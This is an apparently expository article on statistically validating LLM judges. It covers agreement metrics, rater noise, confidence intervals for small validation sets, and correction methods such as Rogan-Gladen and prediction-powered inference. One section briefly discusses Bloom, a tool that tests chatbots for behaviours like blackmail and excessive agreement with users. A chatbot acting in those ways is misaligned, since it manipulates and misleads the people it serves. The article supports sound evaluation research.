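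Researchers who study harmful replies have drawn different conclusions about kappa. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports percent agreement alongside kappa, since kappa can be low even when judges mostly match. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which tested replies to users showing signs of psychosis, uses kappa because it handles unequal labels. Its three judges reached kappas of 0.56, 0.68 and 0.75 against the human consensus. Kappa handles unequal labels in one respect, since an evaluator gains nothing by always choosing the common label. But these three values can be compared with each other only because the judges labelled the same replies, and they cannot be compared with a kappa from a dataset where harm is more or less common.

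### The case for Youden's J

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that J is the right measure when the purpose is to compare how often different models do something wrong. If a share x of a chatbot's conversations is truly faulty, the evaluator will flag a share

y = sensitivity · x + (1 − specificity) · (1 − x)

Subtracting this equation for one chatbot from the same equation for another gives

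difference in y = J · difference in x

If two chatbots have faults in 20% and 10% of their conversations, the evaluator in the example would flag 23% and 16.5%. The measured difference is 6.5 points, which is the true difference of 10 points multiplied by the J of 0.65. With a J of 0, the difference would disappear. For reporting, Collot and colleagues prefer balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. It equals (J + 1)/2, so it ranks evaluators in the same order as J.

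In one comparison, two judges label the same 1,000 replies, 8.3% of which break a rule. Judge A has a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.85, and judge B has 0.57 and 0.92. B scores higher on percent agreement with the correct labels (90% to 85%) and on kappa calculated from the same counts (0.42 to 0.38). A scores higher on Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 (0.61 to 0.49).

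Collot and colleagues call A the better judge, but J doesn't account for random variation. A flags more replies than B, so the share it flags varies more from sample to sample. For chatbots that break the rule in about 8.3% of replies, this variation is about 25% larger for A than for B, and A's J is also about 25% higher. Detecting a given difference between such chatbots would therefore take about the same number of replies with either judge. If violations were much rarer, it would take fewer replies with B.

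A simulation supports J more broadly. In each of 100,000 rounds, the researchers generated three judges with random error rates and five chatbots with violation rates between 1% and 50%. Choosing the judge with the highest balanced accuracy yielded the best ranking of the chatbots in 75% of rounds, compared with 68% for percent agreement. The advantage of balanced accuracy was larger when violations were rare in the validation set. The simulation did not include kappa. Many of its judges were also worse than chance, so the margin may differ for the judges a real team would consider.

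The argument also assumes that the evaluator has the same error rates for every chatbot. If it rates one of them more leniently, perhaps because the same language model underlies both, it can show a difference that does not exist, even when overall agreement is high. Collot and colleagues acknowledge this. They also dismiss correction for chance as irrelevant when the correct labels are known, but for conversations the labels treated as correct are usually opinions, which differ from person to person.

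### Human agreement as a yardstick

Because people disagree, researchers often compare an evaluator's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), three pairs of people each labelled 30 chatbot replies as breaking a given rule or not. Members of a pair agreed on 88.9% of the replies, with a kappa of 0.76. The LLM judge agreed with individual raters on 86.7%, with a kappa of 0.71. The rarity of violations affects both kappas similarly because the replies were the same, so comparing them is more informative than looking at either alone.

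Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this comparison into a statistical test. It needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 items. The researcher sets one rater aside and checks, for each item, whether the evaluator or that rater comes closer to the remaining raters. A tie counts as a win for both. Because human ratings cost more, the researcher then makes a deduction from the rater's share of wins. The evaluator beats the rater if its own share is still significantly higher than the reduced one. The researcher repeats this with each rater in turn, and the evaluator passes if it beats at least half of them.

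*LEXam* (2025) applied the test to 50 answers to law exam questions, with three experts and no deduction. The experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.70. A panel of LLM judges beat each expert at predicting the other two experts' scores.

That standard is easy to meet when raters are inconsistent, because each of them predicts the others badly. *AltRA-Test* (2026) presents a variant that compares agreement in panels that include the LLM with agreement in all-human panels, and it advises against using the variant when human agreement is very low. In a check on 300 items with known answers, people were right 94% of the time on average. Of 45 combinations of model and prompt, nine were at least that accurate. Eight of those nine passed the test, and the other 36 combinations all failed.

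### How rater noise limits correlation

Inconsistent raters also limit how high an evaluator's correlation can go. Write a human rating as Y = T + E, where T is the average that an endless supply of raters would give the conversation, and E is one rater's error, unrelated to T. Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from T:

R = Var(T) / Var(Y)

Now take an ideal evaluator whose score is exactly T. Because E is unrelated to T, the covariance of T and Y is simply Var(T). The evaluator's correlation with the ratings is therefore

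Var(T) / √[Var(T) · Var(Y)] = √R

If a single rating has a reliability of 0.5, even an evaluator that predicts the true scores perfectly has a correlation of only √0.5, or about 0.71, with those ratings. Averaging ratings from five raters raises the reliability to 5 × 0.5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 0.83, and the highest expected correlation to about 0.91.

Many human ratings are less reliable than that. In Müller and colleagues' conversations about movies, one rating of how human the recommender seemed had a reliability of 0.12, so no evaluator could be expected to correlate with it above 0.35. *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of how people judge meaning, estimates that a reliability of 0.90 takes about 14 raters per item when people judge items out of context and 25 to 29 when they judge them in context.

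People's agreement with each other is lower than this limit. For two single raters, the expected correlation is R, or 0.5 in the example. For one rater and the average of five others, it is √(0.5 × 0.83), or about 0.65. An evaluator that reaches 0.75 against that average does better than a typical person but is still well below the limit of 0.91. It can do better because its error may be smaller than a single rater's. Human-to-human agreement is therefore a useful comparison, but not an upper limit for an evaluator tested against averaged ratings.

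In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 trained raters scored recordings of people speaking a second language. For fluency, reliability was 0.37 for a single rater and 0.98 for the raters' average. The formula predicts a correlation of 0.60 between one rater and the average, and the researchers measured 0.62. An ideal scorer could reach at most 0.99, and their automatic scorer did better than the single rater.

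*How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) calls both figures noise ceilings, though only the one based on reliability is an upper bound. Even that bound applies only to agreement with average opinion. If nearly all raters overrate long replies, that preference is part of T, and an evaluator that also overrates them will come closer to the bound.

A single correlation for the whole validation set can also hide where an evaluator fails. *Beyond correlation* (2024) therefore separates the items by how much people disagreed. If an evaluator does badly on items where people agreed, noise in the human ratings can't explain the result.

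### When more than one label is reasonable

A reply may be read as either rude or playful, but most rating tasks require raters to pick one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can lead researchers to choose the wrong evaluator.

In an invented example, 60 of 100 replies are clearly harmful or clearly acceptable, and 40 could reasonably be called either. When people have to choose, they call all 40 acceptable. Judge A labels the 60 clear replies correctly but calls the ambiguous ones harmful, so it agrees with people on 60% of replies. Judge B calls the ambiguous ones acceptable but gets 20 of the clear ones wrong, so it agrees on 80%. The usual check of agreement with people would select B, although all of A's labels are reasonable and 20 of B's are plainly wrong.

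Guerdan and colleagues' remedy is to let raters mark every label they consider reasonable. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models, judges selected using single-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges selected using these fuller ratings.

An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), separates three sources of variation in human labels: real differences in how people read a reply, lapses of attention, and how people choose when two labels seem equally good. Single-choice ratings mix all three. More raters per reply would not help in the example above, because everyone resolves the ambiguity in the same direction.

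Even when raters mark every label they consider reasonable, researchers who want to know what share of replies is harmful have to decide how many raters must mark "harmful" before a reply counts as harmful. For a yes-or-no question, researchers can get the same information by adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable.

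## What a small validation set can show

Researchers often check an automatic evaluator on only 40 to 60 rated conversations, and Kim (2026) notes in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* that they seldom justify the number. A set this small can show that an evaluator is far better than chance, but the results are usually too imprecise to show which of two good evaluators is better, or whether an evaluator works for each kind of fault it is meant to detect.

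### Bloom's 40 transcripts

Bloom is an open-source tool from Anthropic that tests chatbots for a behaviour a researcher describes, such as blackmail or excessive agreement with the user (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, *Bloom*, 2025). Language models write scenarios that might provoke the behaviour, play the user in conversations with the chatbot under test, and score each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the chatbot showed the behaviour. Bloom's main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

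To check the scoring, the team hand-labelled 40 transcripts that covered 12 behaviours and included low, middling and high scores. Eleven language models (12 according to an appendix) then scored the same transcripts as candidate judges. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest Spearman correlation with the human labels, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75.

Another 40 transcripts would have given somewhat different correlations. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over repeated samples, it contains the true value 95% of the time. To find it for a correlation r, one first converts r to

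z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

because random error affects z almost equally in both directions, which is not true of a high correlation. For a Spearman correlation over n items, the standard error of z (the typical size of its random error) is about

√[(1 + r²/2) / (n − 3)]

With r = 0.86 and n = 40, z is 1.293 and its standard error is 0.192. The interval for z is 1.293 ± 1.96 × 0.192, or 0.92 to 1.67, which converts back to correlations of 0.72 to 0.93. The same calculation for Sonnet 4.5 gives 0.54 to 0.87. Opus 4.1 clearly ranks such transcripts much as the team did, but its true correlation could be anywhere from fairly good to excellent.

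The correlation may also be lower in ordinary use, because the team chose transcripts to cover the score range. If the human scores varied half as much and the judge's errors stayed the same size, a correlation of 0.86 would fall to about 0.64.

Gupta and colleagues care more about the two ends of the ranking than about the whole, since Bloom counts high scores. When they grouped the scores into low, medium and high, Opus 4.1 and the human labels agreed most often on the low and high groups. In a few transcripts, one score was low and the other high. The team found no systematic error in these disagreements and attributed them to things like technical jargon and borderline behaviour that people could interpret differently. However, there were too few cases to rule out a systematic error.

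They also warn that a judge may not be able to verify difficult maths or code. Apart from tests on deliberately altered models, the 40 transcripts are their main evidence that the judge's scores are accurate.

### Choosing the best of several judges

The overlap between the intervals for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 does not settle whether one is the better judge, because both scored the same transcripts. An unusually easy set would have raised both correlations. Much of that effect cancels out when one correlation is subtracted from the other, which the separate intervals don't take into account.

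Suppose judge A agrees with people on 45 of 50 conversations and judge B on 38. Their intervals, 79% to 96% and 63% to 86%, overlap. If A was right wherever B was, the judges differ on only seven conversations, all in A's favour. Two equally good judges would split seven conversations that unevenly 1.6% of the time, so A is probably better. But A might have been right on 12 conversations that B got wrong, and B right on five that A got wrong. Equally good judges would produce a split at least that uneven 14% of the time. The totals are the same in both cases, so researchers who compare two judges should also report how often each was right when the other was wrong.

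In Bloom's case, the gap between 0.86 and 0.75 could easily be due to chance if the two judges' errors are uncorrelated, but it would be statistically significant if their errors had a correlation of about 0.65 or more. These two judges agreed with each other more than any other pair did, which makes correlated errors, and therefore a real difference, more plausible. The comparison with the other nine models was less fair because the team had refined its prompts by studying the Claude models' mistakes. The team considers this part of the reason the Claude models did best.

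Picking the best of 11 judges also tends to make the winner look better than it is, because the winner is often a judge that happened to suit these particular transcripts. Suppose all 11 judges had a true correlation of 0.80, and the random errors in their measured correlations were correlated at 0.5. With 40 transcripts, the best judge would score about 0.86 on average by luck alone, and the second best about 0.85. Bloom's second-best judge scored only 0.75, so the 11 judges were probably not equally good, and luck probably added less to the winner's score than in this example. Scoring a fresh set of labelled transcripts with the winning judge alone would remove this bias.

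### Too few transcripts for each behaviour

With 40 transcripts spread across 12 behaviours, each behaviour has between three and four on average. A judge that put three transcripts in random order would match the human order one time in six. A judge could also fail completely on one behaviour without much effect on the overall correlation. Someone who uses Bloom to measure blackmail therefore has evidence that the judge works across a mixture of behaviours, but almost none that it works for blackmail. Checking each of the 12 behaviours with 50 transcripts would take 600 transcripts.

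Harfi, Salimi and colleagues (2026) divided a small set in a similar way and published the intervals in *ProactBench*, which tests whether chatbots act on needs that users imply but do not state. People rated 60 replies as pass, partial or fail, and 45 received at least three usable ratings. On those 45, the LLM judge's weighted kappa with the majority of raters was 0.59, with an interval of 0.34 to 0.79. On the 14 replies that tested whether the chatbot could infer a need from a single detail, kappa was 0.40, with an interval of 0.02 to 0.84. That interval runs from almost no agreement beyond chance to very close agreement.

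The overall kappa may also be slightly too high because the team excluded one rater whose agreement with the judge was close to chance. They had set this rule in advance to
remove careless raters, but it could also remove careful ones who disagree with the judge.

### Percentages, rare faults and a handful of chatbots

For a percentage, such as the share of conversations on which an evaluator agrees with people, a good choice for small samples is the Wilson interval. If p is the observed share and n the number of conversations, its limits are

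(p + k²/2n ± k√[p(1 − p)/n + k²/4n²]) / (1 + k²/n), with k = 1.96

If an evaluator labels 45 of 50 conversations correctly, its measured accuracy is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 79% to 96%. Its true error rate could be anywhere from about one conversation in 25 to one in five.

Now suppose only five of the 50 conversations are faulty, and the evaluator catches four. Its measured sensitivity is 80%, but the interval runs from about 38% to 96% because the estimate uses only the five faulty conversations. An evaluator that catches only half of all faults would catch at least four of five about 19% of the time.

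System-level results can be even less certain because each chatbot counts as one item. Suppose an evaluator's average scores for five chatbots have a Pearson correlation of 0.9 with the human averages. The standard error of Fisher's z is 1/√(n − 3), so the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.09 to 0.99. A Spearman correlation of 0.9 over five chatbots means that the evaluator swapped two neighbours in the human ranking. A random order would do at least that well one time in 24.

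*The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (Wei and Jia, 2021) discusses two further problems with such correlations. A high value may not recur when researchers repeat the study, and a single unusually good or bad system can inflate a Pearson correlation. Suppose people give five chatbots average ratings of 1.0, 4.0, 4.1, 4.2 and 4.3, and an evaluator gives the same chatbots 1.0, 4.3, 4.2, 4.1 and 4.0. The evaluator ranks the four good chatbots in reverse order, but its correlation with the human ratings is 0.99.

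These intervals depend on several assumptions:

- The conversations are a random sample of those the evaluator will score later.
- Each conversation is independent of the others.
- The human labels are correct.
- Nobody chose or adjusted the evaluator using the same conversations.

The interval for five chatbots also depends on their being a random sample from a larger population and on their averages being roughly normally distributed. Researchers seldom choose chatbots at random, and the formula is only a rough guide with so few. For a team that only wants to rank those five chatbots, the number of conversations with each matters more. Wei and Jia found that when two systems are close in quality, even perfectly consistent raters would need to judge an impractically large number of outputs to identify the better one.

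### Interval methods for fewer than 100 items

Some common ways of calculating an interval fail when there are few items. The simplest formula for a percentage, p ± 1.96√[p(1 − p)/n], gives 45% to 115% for four faults caught out of five. The bootstrap draws many new samples at random from the rated items, with repeats allowed, and usually takes the middle 95% of the results. If an evaluator was right on all 50 items, every new sample will be 100% correct too, so the interval will be 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval for the same 50 items is 93% to 100%.

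Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared interval methods by simulating small AI evaluations. The scores were pass/fail results, numbers between 0 and 1, and ratings from 1 to 5. Some sets were evenly spread, and in others nearly all items passed or nearly all failed. The true average of simulated scores is known, so Arawjo could count how often each method's interval contained it. He also drew small samples from large real benchmarks and treated the full benchmark's average as the truth.

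Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for a single pass rate. Bootstrap intervals were too narrow in nearly all the simulations, so they contained the true value less often than they should have. No bootstrap method gave reliable intervals for the difference between two systems with pass/fail results on the same items, even with 100 items. A bootstrap version that adds a little noise to each new sample was reliable for ratings and other numerical scores, but its intervals became too wide. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items.

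These simulations tested averages and differences between averages, so they don't show directly how well the bootstrap works for kappa or correlations. Harfi and colleagues used the bootstrap for their kappas, and those intervals may also be too narrow. Arawjo's free package, evalstats, chooses a method automatically and reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Two of ProactBench's three categories have fewer than that, with 13 and 14 replies.

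The table shows how the number of conversations affects the 95% interval for three results. The intervals for percentages are Wilson intervals, and those for correlations come from the Spearman formula given for Bloom. The last column applies if 10% of the conversations are faulty.

| Rated conversations | 90% labelled correctly | Spearman correlation of 0.80 | 80% of faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
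| 50 | 79% to 96% | 0.65 to 0.89 | 38% to 96% |
| 100 | 83% to 94% | 0.70 to 0.87 | 49% to 94% |
| 200 | 85% to 93% | 0.73 to 0.85 | 58% to 92% |
| 500 | 87% to 92% | 0.76 to 0.83 | 67% to 89% |
| 1,000 | 88% to 92% | 0.77 to 0.82 | 71% to 87% |

Halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many conversations. Fifty conversations may be enough to reject a bad evaluator, but precisely estimating how many rare faults an evaluator catches can take more than 1,000 randomly chosen conversations.

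### Several turns from one conversation

Rating several replies from each conversation is an easy way to enlarge a validation set, but the added replies provide less information than the same number from new conversations. For example, if the evaluator mistakes a running joke between a user and a chatbot for rudeness, it will probably make the same mistake about every reply that continues the joke.

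If each conversation contributes m replies, and c is the correlation between the evaluator's errors on replies from the same conversation, then n replies are worth about

n / [1 + (m − 1) · c]

independent ones. With 50 conversations, six replies from each and a correlation of 0.3, the 300 replies are worth about 120. An interval calculated as if all 300 were independent would be too narrow by more than a third.

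Items can be related in other ways too. ProactBench's full set has 624 scored turns, but these come from 198 conversations, which the team built from only 25 scenarios by varying the user's writing style. In *EUDAIMONIA*, the judge's kappa comes from 180 comparisons with human labels but only 90 replies, so a reply the judge misjudges usually counts twice.

*MSI-Bench* (2026), which tests voice assistants in conversations with several speakers, had a larger validation set. Eleven people gave 869 pass-or-fail labels on whether responses met specific requirements. The judge agreed with 82.6% of the labels, for a kappa of 0.63 with an interval of 0.57 to 0.69. But the labels cover only 216 responses, with two to four requirements per response and often two labels per requirement. The interval would be about 0.58 to 0.68 for 869 independent labels and about 0.52 to 0.74 for 216. The published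 interval is close to the first, so it is probably too narrow unless the judge's errors on the same response are almost unrelated.

Researchers can avoid the problem by rating one reply per conversation. If they rate more, they can calculate the evaluator's accuracy for each conversation and base the confidence interval on how much those accuracies vary.

### Two recent validations

In *MTMCS-Bench*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on conversations about images in which a user's harmful aim either emerges gradually or appears at the start and then becomes less apparent. An LLM judge scored the models' replies from 1 to 5 for safety, or for helpfulness when the user's aim was harmless. To validate the judge, the team had people score 50 randomly chosen cases using the same instructions.

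The published comparison contains only average scores, and only for GPT-4.1, one of the tested models. On the conversations that became harmful gradually, the judge's average for safety was 2.77 and the human average was 2.81. The other three pairs of averages were at least as close. These small differences are evidence that the judge was neither much too strict nor much too lenient with GPT-4.1. They are weak evidence that the judge can identify unsafe replies, because averages can match when individual scores do not.

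The results for GPT-4.1 also cannot show whether the judge treats all 15 models alike, which matters most for ranking them. The number of scores behind each average is unclear. The judge gives whole-number scores, and 50 or fewer whole numbers cannot average 3.01, one of the published figures. The team may have averaged repeated scores or used more conversations than it describes. The check would have been much more informative if the team had published the correlation between individual human and judge scores, or a table of how often each human score went with each judge score.

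Moore, An and colleagues (2026) compared individual results in *NC-Bench*, which tests whether a chatbot makes the right kind of conversational move, such as repeating its last sentence when the user did not hear it. An LLM judge labels the move, and fixed rules convert the label into a pass or a fail. One person labelled 60 responses without seeing the judge's labels. The person's and the judge's labels matched for 78.3% of the responses, and the pass-or-fail results matched for 95%, with a kappa of 0.90.

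For 57 matches out of 60, the Wilson interval is 86% to 98%, which corresponds to a kappa between about 0.72 and 0.97. The judge therefore reproduces this person's pass-or-fail decisions well overall. But the set had only two to eight responses for each type of situation, too few to estimate the judge's accuracy on any one type precisely. Even if the judge had been right on all eight responses to requests for repetition, its accuracy on such requests could be as low as 68%. With two out of two, it could be as low as 34%.

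Only one person assigned these labels, so it is also impossible to tell how far another person would agree with them. Moore and colleagues name this as a limitation. Their second LLM judge matched the person's pass-or-fail results as often as the first did, so the result is less likely to depend on one judge model. But two models can share a misunderstanding that a second person would notice.

The team included extra responses from the four situations in which chatbots failed most often. By the team's counts, responses from these situations make up 45% of the validation set but 31% of the benchmark, so the 95% agreement does not quite estimate agreement on the whole benchmark.

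### Adding rare cases on purpose

It often makes sense to include extra examples of difficult or rare cases. If 2% of conversations are faulty, a random sample of 100 will contain about two faulty ones, far too few to measure sensitivity. But adding extra cases makes the sample less like ordinary conversations, which changes most measures of agreement.

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find survey comments by people whose opinions on a policy were settled before the experiment. The model put only about 10% of comments in this group. For validation, two people labelled 100 randomly selected comments and another 100 chosen to include 55 that an earlier version of the prompt had flagged. The paper reported results with and without this enrichment.

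The model's kappa with the first person was 0.91 on all 200 comments but 0.71 on the random 100, with an interval of 0.39 to 0.93. Kappa falls when positive comments are rare, but that should also lower the two people's agreement with each other, which fell only from 0.83 to 0.80. Choosing comments by the model's own earlier labels may therefore have raised its kappa on the full set, a risk that Ashkinaze and colleagues point out. The difference could also be chance, since the random part had only about ten positive comments.

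To estimate how an evaluator performs on ordinary conversations, researchers can weight each rated conversation by 1 divided by its probability of selection. Suppose an evaluator flags 500 of 10,000 conversations. Human raters check 100 flagged and 100 unflagged conversations, chosen at random, and find 60 faults among the flagged ones and 2 among the unflagged. Each flagged conversation in the sample represents five conversations, and each unflagged one represents 95.

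| | Rated sample | Weighted to all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Faults the evaluator flagged | 60 | 300 |
| Faults it missed | 2 | 190 |
| Sensitivity | 97% | 61% |
| Specificity | 71% | 98% |

The evaluator misses more than a third of the faults and seldom flags a sound conversation. Without weights, it appears to catch nearly every fault and raise many false alarms.

The weights are correct only if the team knows how likely each conversation was to be selected. Kim therefore recommends setting these probabilities in advance, and criticises the common practice of validating on whatever conversations are convenient. Hand-picking conversations with interesting faults can help a team find an evaluator's weaknesses, but no weighting can turn the results into an estimate of how the evaluator performs in ordinary use.

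Weighting also does not make the estimate precise. In the example, the estimated number of missed faults depends on two conversations. The Wilson interval for two faults in 100 is about 0.5% to 7%, so the evaluator could have missed about 50 to 670 faults, and its sensitivity could be between 31% and 85%. Rating more flagged conversations would hardly narrow that range, so the team would have to rate more unflagged ones, ideally oversampling those the evaluator came close to flagging.

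## Correcting evaluator scores with a sample of human ratings

Researchers can use human ratings to correct an evaluator's scores, but they often use the ratings only to decide whether the evaluator is good enough, and then report its scores unchanged. To make the correction, people rate a random sample of the conversations under study, called the correction sample, and the evaluator scores all the conversations, including that sample. Comparing the evaluator's scores with the human ratings on the sample shows how far off the evaluator is on average, and a formula then removes this error from the overall result.

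### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an example of an evaluator with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. It passes 90% of the good replies and wrongly passes 30% of the bad ones. If a share x of a chatbot's replies is truly good, the evaluator passes a share

y = 0.9x + 0.3(1 − x) = 0.3 + 0.6x

y is 42% for a chatbot with 20% good replies and 84% for one with 90%. Raw scores therefore make poor chatbots look better than they are and good chatbots look worse. The two kinds of error cancel only when 75% of replies are good. Scoring more replies does not correct this, because the evaluator makes errors at the same rates on the new ones.

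If the error rates are known, one can work backwards from y to x. Replacing 0.9 with the sensitivity and 0.3 with 1 − specificity, then solving for x, gives

x = (y + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, from a 1978 paper on using an imperfect screening test to estimate how common a disease is. If the evaluator in the example passes 60% of a chatbot's replies, the corrected share is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.60, or 50%.

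The denominator is Youden's J. Dividing by it restores differences that the evaluator has shrunk, but also enlarges random errors. With a J of 0.2, an error of one point in y becomes an error of five points in x.

In practice, researchers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from the correction sample, which adds more random error. If the evaluator scores N replies, and people rate n₁ good ones and n₀ bad ones, the variance of the corrected share is about

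[y(1 − y)/N + (1 − x)² · specificity · (1 − specificity)/n₀ + x² · sensitivity · (1 − sensitivity)/n₁] / J²

Scoring more replies with the evaluator reduces only the first term. With 100 good and 100 bad replies in the correction sample, the corrected 50% has a margin of error of about 9 points, even if the evaluator scores a million replies. Lee and colleagues narrow the interval by first rating about ten replies of each kind, then adding more of whichever kind contributes more to the error. This requires a way to find good and bad replies before people rate them.

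### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the average score directly, without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Let H be the human rating of a conversation and E the evaluator's score. Over any set of conversations,

average H = average E − average (E − H)

We can compute the first average on the right from the evaluator's scores on thousands of conversations. The second is the evaluator's average error, which we estimate from the correction sample. PPI therefore takes the average score on the unrated conversations and subtracts the average error in the sample. This works for both ratings from 1 to 5 and yes-or-no labels, and it doesn't require knowing why the evaluator is wrong.

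Suppose a team has 10,000 conversations and people rate a random sample of 200. They rate 110 as good (55%) and 90 as bad. The evaluator passes 99 of the good ones and 27 of the bad ones, or 63% of the sample, so its pass rate is 8 points too high. It passes 60% of the other 9,800 conversations. The prediction-powered inference (PPI) estimate subtracts the 8 points from that 60%, which gives 52%.

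The same estimate can be written as 55% + (60% − 63%). The evaluator passed more of the sample than of the rest, so the sample was probably slightly better than the rest by chance, and the human average of 55% is probably too high. But an evaluator that often errs is weak evidence of this, so it makes sense to adjust by only part of the difference:

estimate = average H in the sample + λ · (average E in the rest − average E in the sample)

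Any fixed weight λ gives the right answer on average, because the sample and the rest differ only by chance. The weight does affect the variance. With n rated conversations out of N, it is

[Var(H) − 2λ · Cov(H, E) + λ² · Var(E)] / n + λ² · Var(E) / (N − n)

Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the best weight:

λ = (1 − n/N) · Cov(H, E) / Var(E)

Researchers call the version with this weight PPI++. If the evaluator's scores are unrelated to the human ratings, the weight is 0 and the estimate is the human average. In the example, the weight is about 0.62.

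The Rogan-Gladen correction fits the same formula. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that it is equivalent to a weight of 1/J. The table compares the methods on the 10,000 conversations.

| Method | Weight λ | Estimated share of good conversations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings alone | 0 | 55% | 48% to 62% |
| PPI++ | 0.62 | 53% | 48% to 59% |
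| PPI | 1 | 52% | 46% to 58% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.67 | 50% | 41% to 59% |

The Rogan-Gladen interval is wider than the one from the human ratings alone, even though it uses 9,800 more scores. The method uses the human ratings only to estimate the evaluator's error rates. It doesn't use them as a direct estimate of the share of good conversations, although humans rated 110 of 200 randomly chosen conversations good.

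### Which correction to use

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this ordering holds generally. For yes-or-no labels and a large random correction sample, PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the evaluator is perfect. PPI++ reaches the smallest variance possible without further assumptions.

They also simulated 2,000 replies with 20, 100 or 200 human labels. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. Intervals based on raw scores were narrow but often missed the true value.

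The results were similar with real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. The researchers took 414 to 494 votes on each of three pairs of models and pretended that only 10% were available. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 each judged the same answers. Over 1,000 random splits, 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide on average and contained the true win rate about 90% of the time. Rogan-Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, too wide to tell much about the win rate. In three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the intervals from raw scores never contained the true win rate.

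However, 41 to 49 votes on their own would give a 90% interval about 25 points wide. The judges' J was only 0.14 to 0.46, so their scores could help little, even with the best correction. PPI++ protected the estimate from bad judges but did not make it more precise than the votes alone.

Rogan-Gladen has an advantage when the correction sample is not a random sample of the conversations under study. Suppose people rated replies from an old version of a chatbot, and 80% of those replies were good, compared with 50% of the new version's. The evaluator with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passes 78% of the old replies and 60% of the new ones. Its pass rate on the old replies is 2 points too low, so PPI adds 2 points to the new version's pass rate and estimates 62%. Rogan-Gladen gives the correct 50%.

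Lee and colleagues recommend it for this reason. But it remains correct only if the evaluator has the same sensitivity and specificity on both sets of replies. For example, if the new version's bad replies are harder to spot, specificity falls and the correction is wrong.

### False findings at high agreement

Many researchers skip the correction when an evaluator agrees closely with people. Arawjo tested this practice with simulated evaluators that scored two equally good groups of items. The evaluators favoured one group by varying amounts and made random errors. He ran standard statistical tests on the uncorrected scores. A test at the usual 5% threshold should find a false difference 5% of the time.

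On five-point ratings, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement on measures such as weighted kappa was about 0.80 to 0.90, a range that researchers often call "almost perfect". The risk returned to 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. On continuous scores, the risk kept rising with the correlation. On yes-or-no labels, the risk fell as Cohen's kappa rose, but even at a kappa of 0.81 about 37% of the tests found a false difference.

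The cause is a small, consistent bias combined with a large number of items. Suppose two chatbots are equally good, and human ratings of their conversations have a standard deviation of 1.1 points. An evaluator overrates one chatbot by 0.1 points, perhaps because that chatbot's replies are longer, and makes random errors of about 0.5 points. The evaluator's scores still have a correlation of about 0.91 with the human ratings. With 100 conversations per chatbot, a standard test finds a false difference 9% of the time. This rises to 46% with 1,000 conversations per chatbot and 99% with 5,000.

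If the random errors were 2 points instead, the correlation would be only 0.48, but with 1,000 conversations per chatbot, the test would find a false difference in about one case in six. The worse evaluator causes fewer false findings because its larger random errors make the bias harder to detect. A bias that is equal for both chatbots cancels in the comparison, so it causes no false findings. A bias of 0.1 points barely changes measures of agreement, and checking the evaluator on ratings pooled from both chatbots does not show which chatbot it favours.

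Arawjo also found such a case in real data, using 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. Trained raters had scored every essay, and their scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). A panel of six language models had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with the raters on 30 essays per topic. Yet the panel's raw scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), because it scored one topic 0.15 points too high and another slightly too low. After a PPI correction based on those 120 essays, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). When he repeated the analysis with 300 random samples of essays, the corrected scores differed significantly between topics 5% of the time.

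In his simulations, corrected tests also stayed close to 5% at every level of agreement. He concludes that researchers should always correct an evaluator's scores before testing for a difference, no matter how high the agreement is.

### Choosing the correction sample

PPI depends on random sampling. If people rate only the conversations that look suspicious, or only the easy ones, the average error they measure will not apply to the rest. In Arawjo's simulations of this, most corrected tests found false differences about 5% of the time on average, but one did so 59% of the time in its worst case. Teams should sample separately for each chatbot. If all the chatbots answered the same user messages, people should rate every chatbot's answer to each sampled message.

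The sample must also be separate from the ratings that the team used to improve the evaluator. Even rewording the prompt after reading a few disagreements counts as tuning, and reusing those ratings makes the correction underestimate the evaluator's error.

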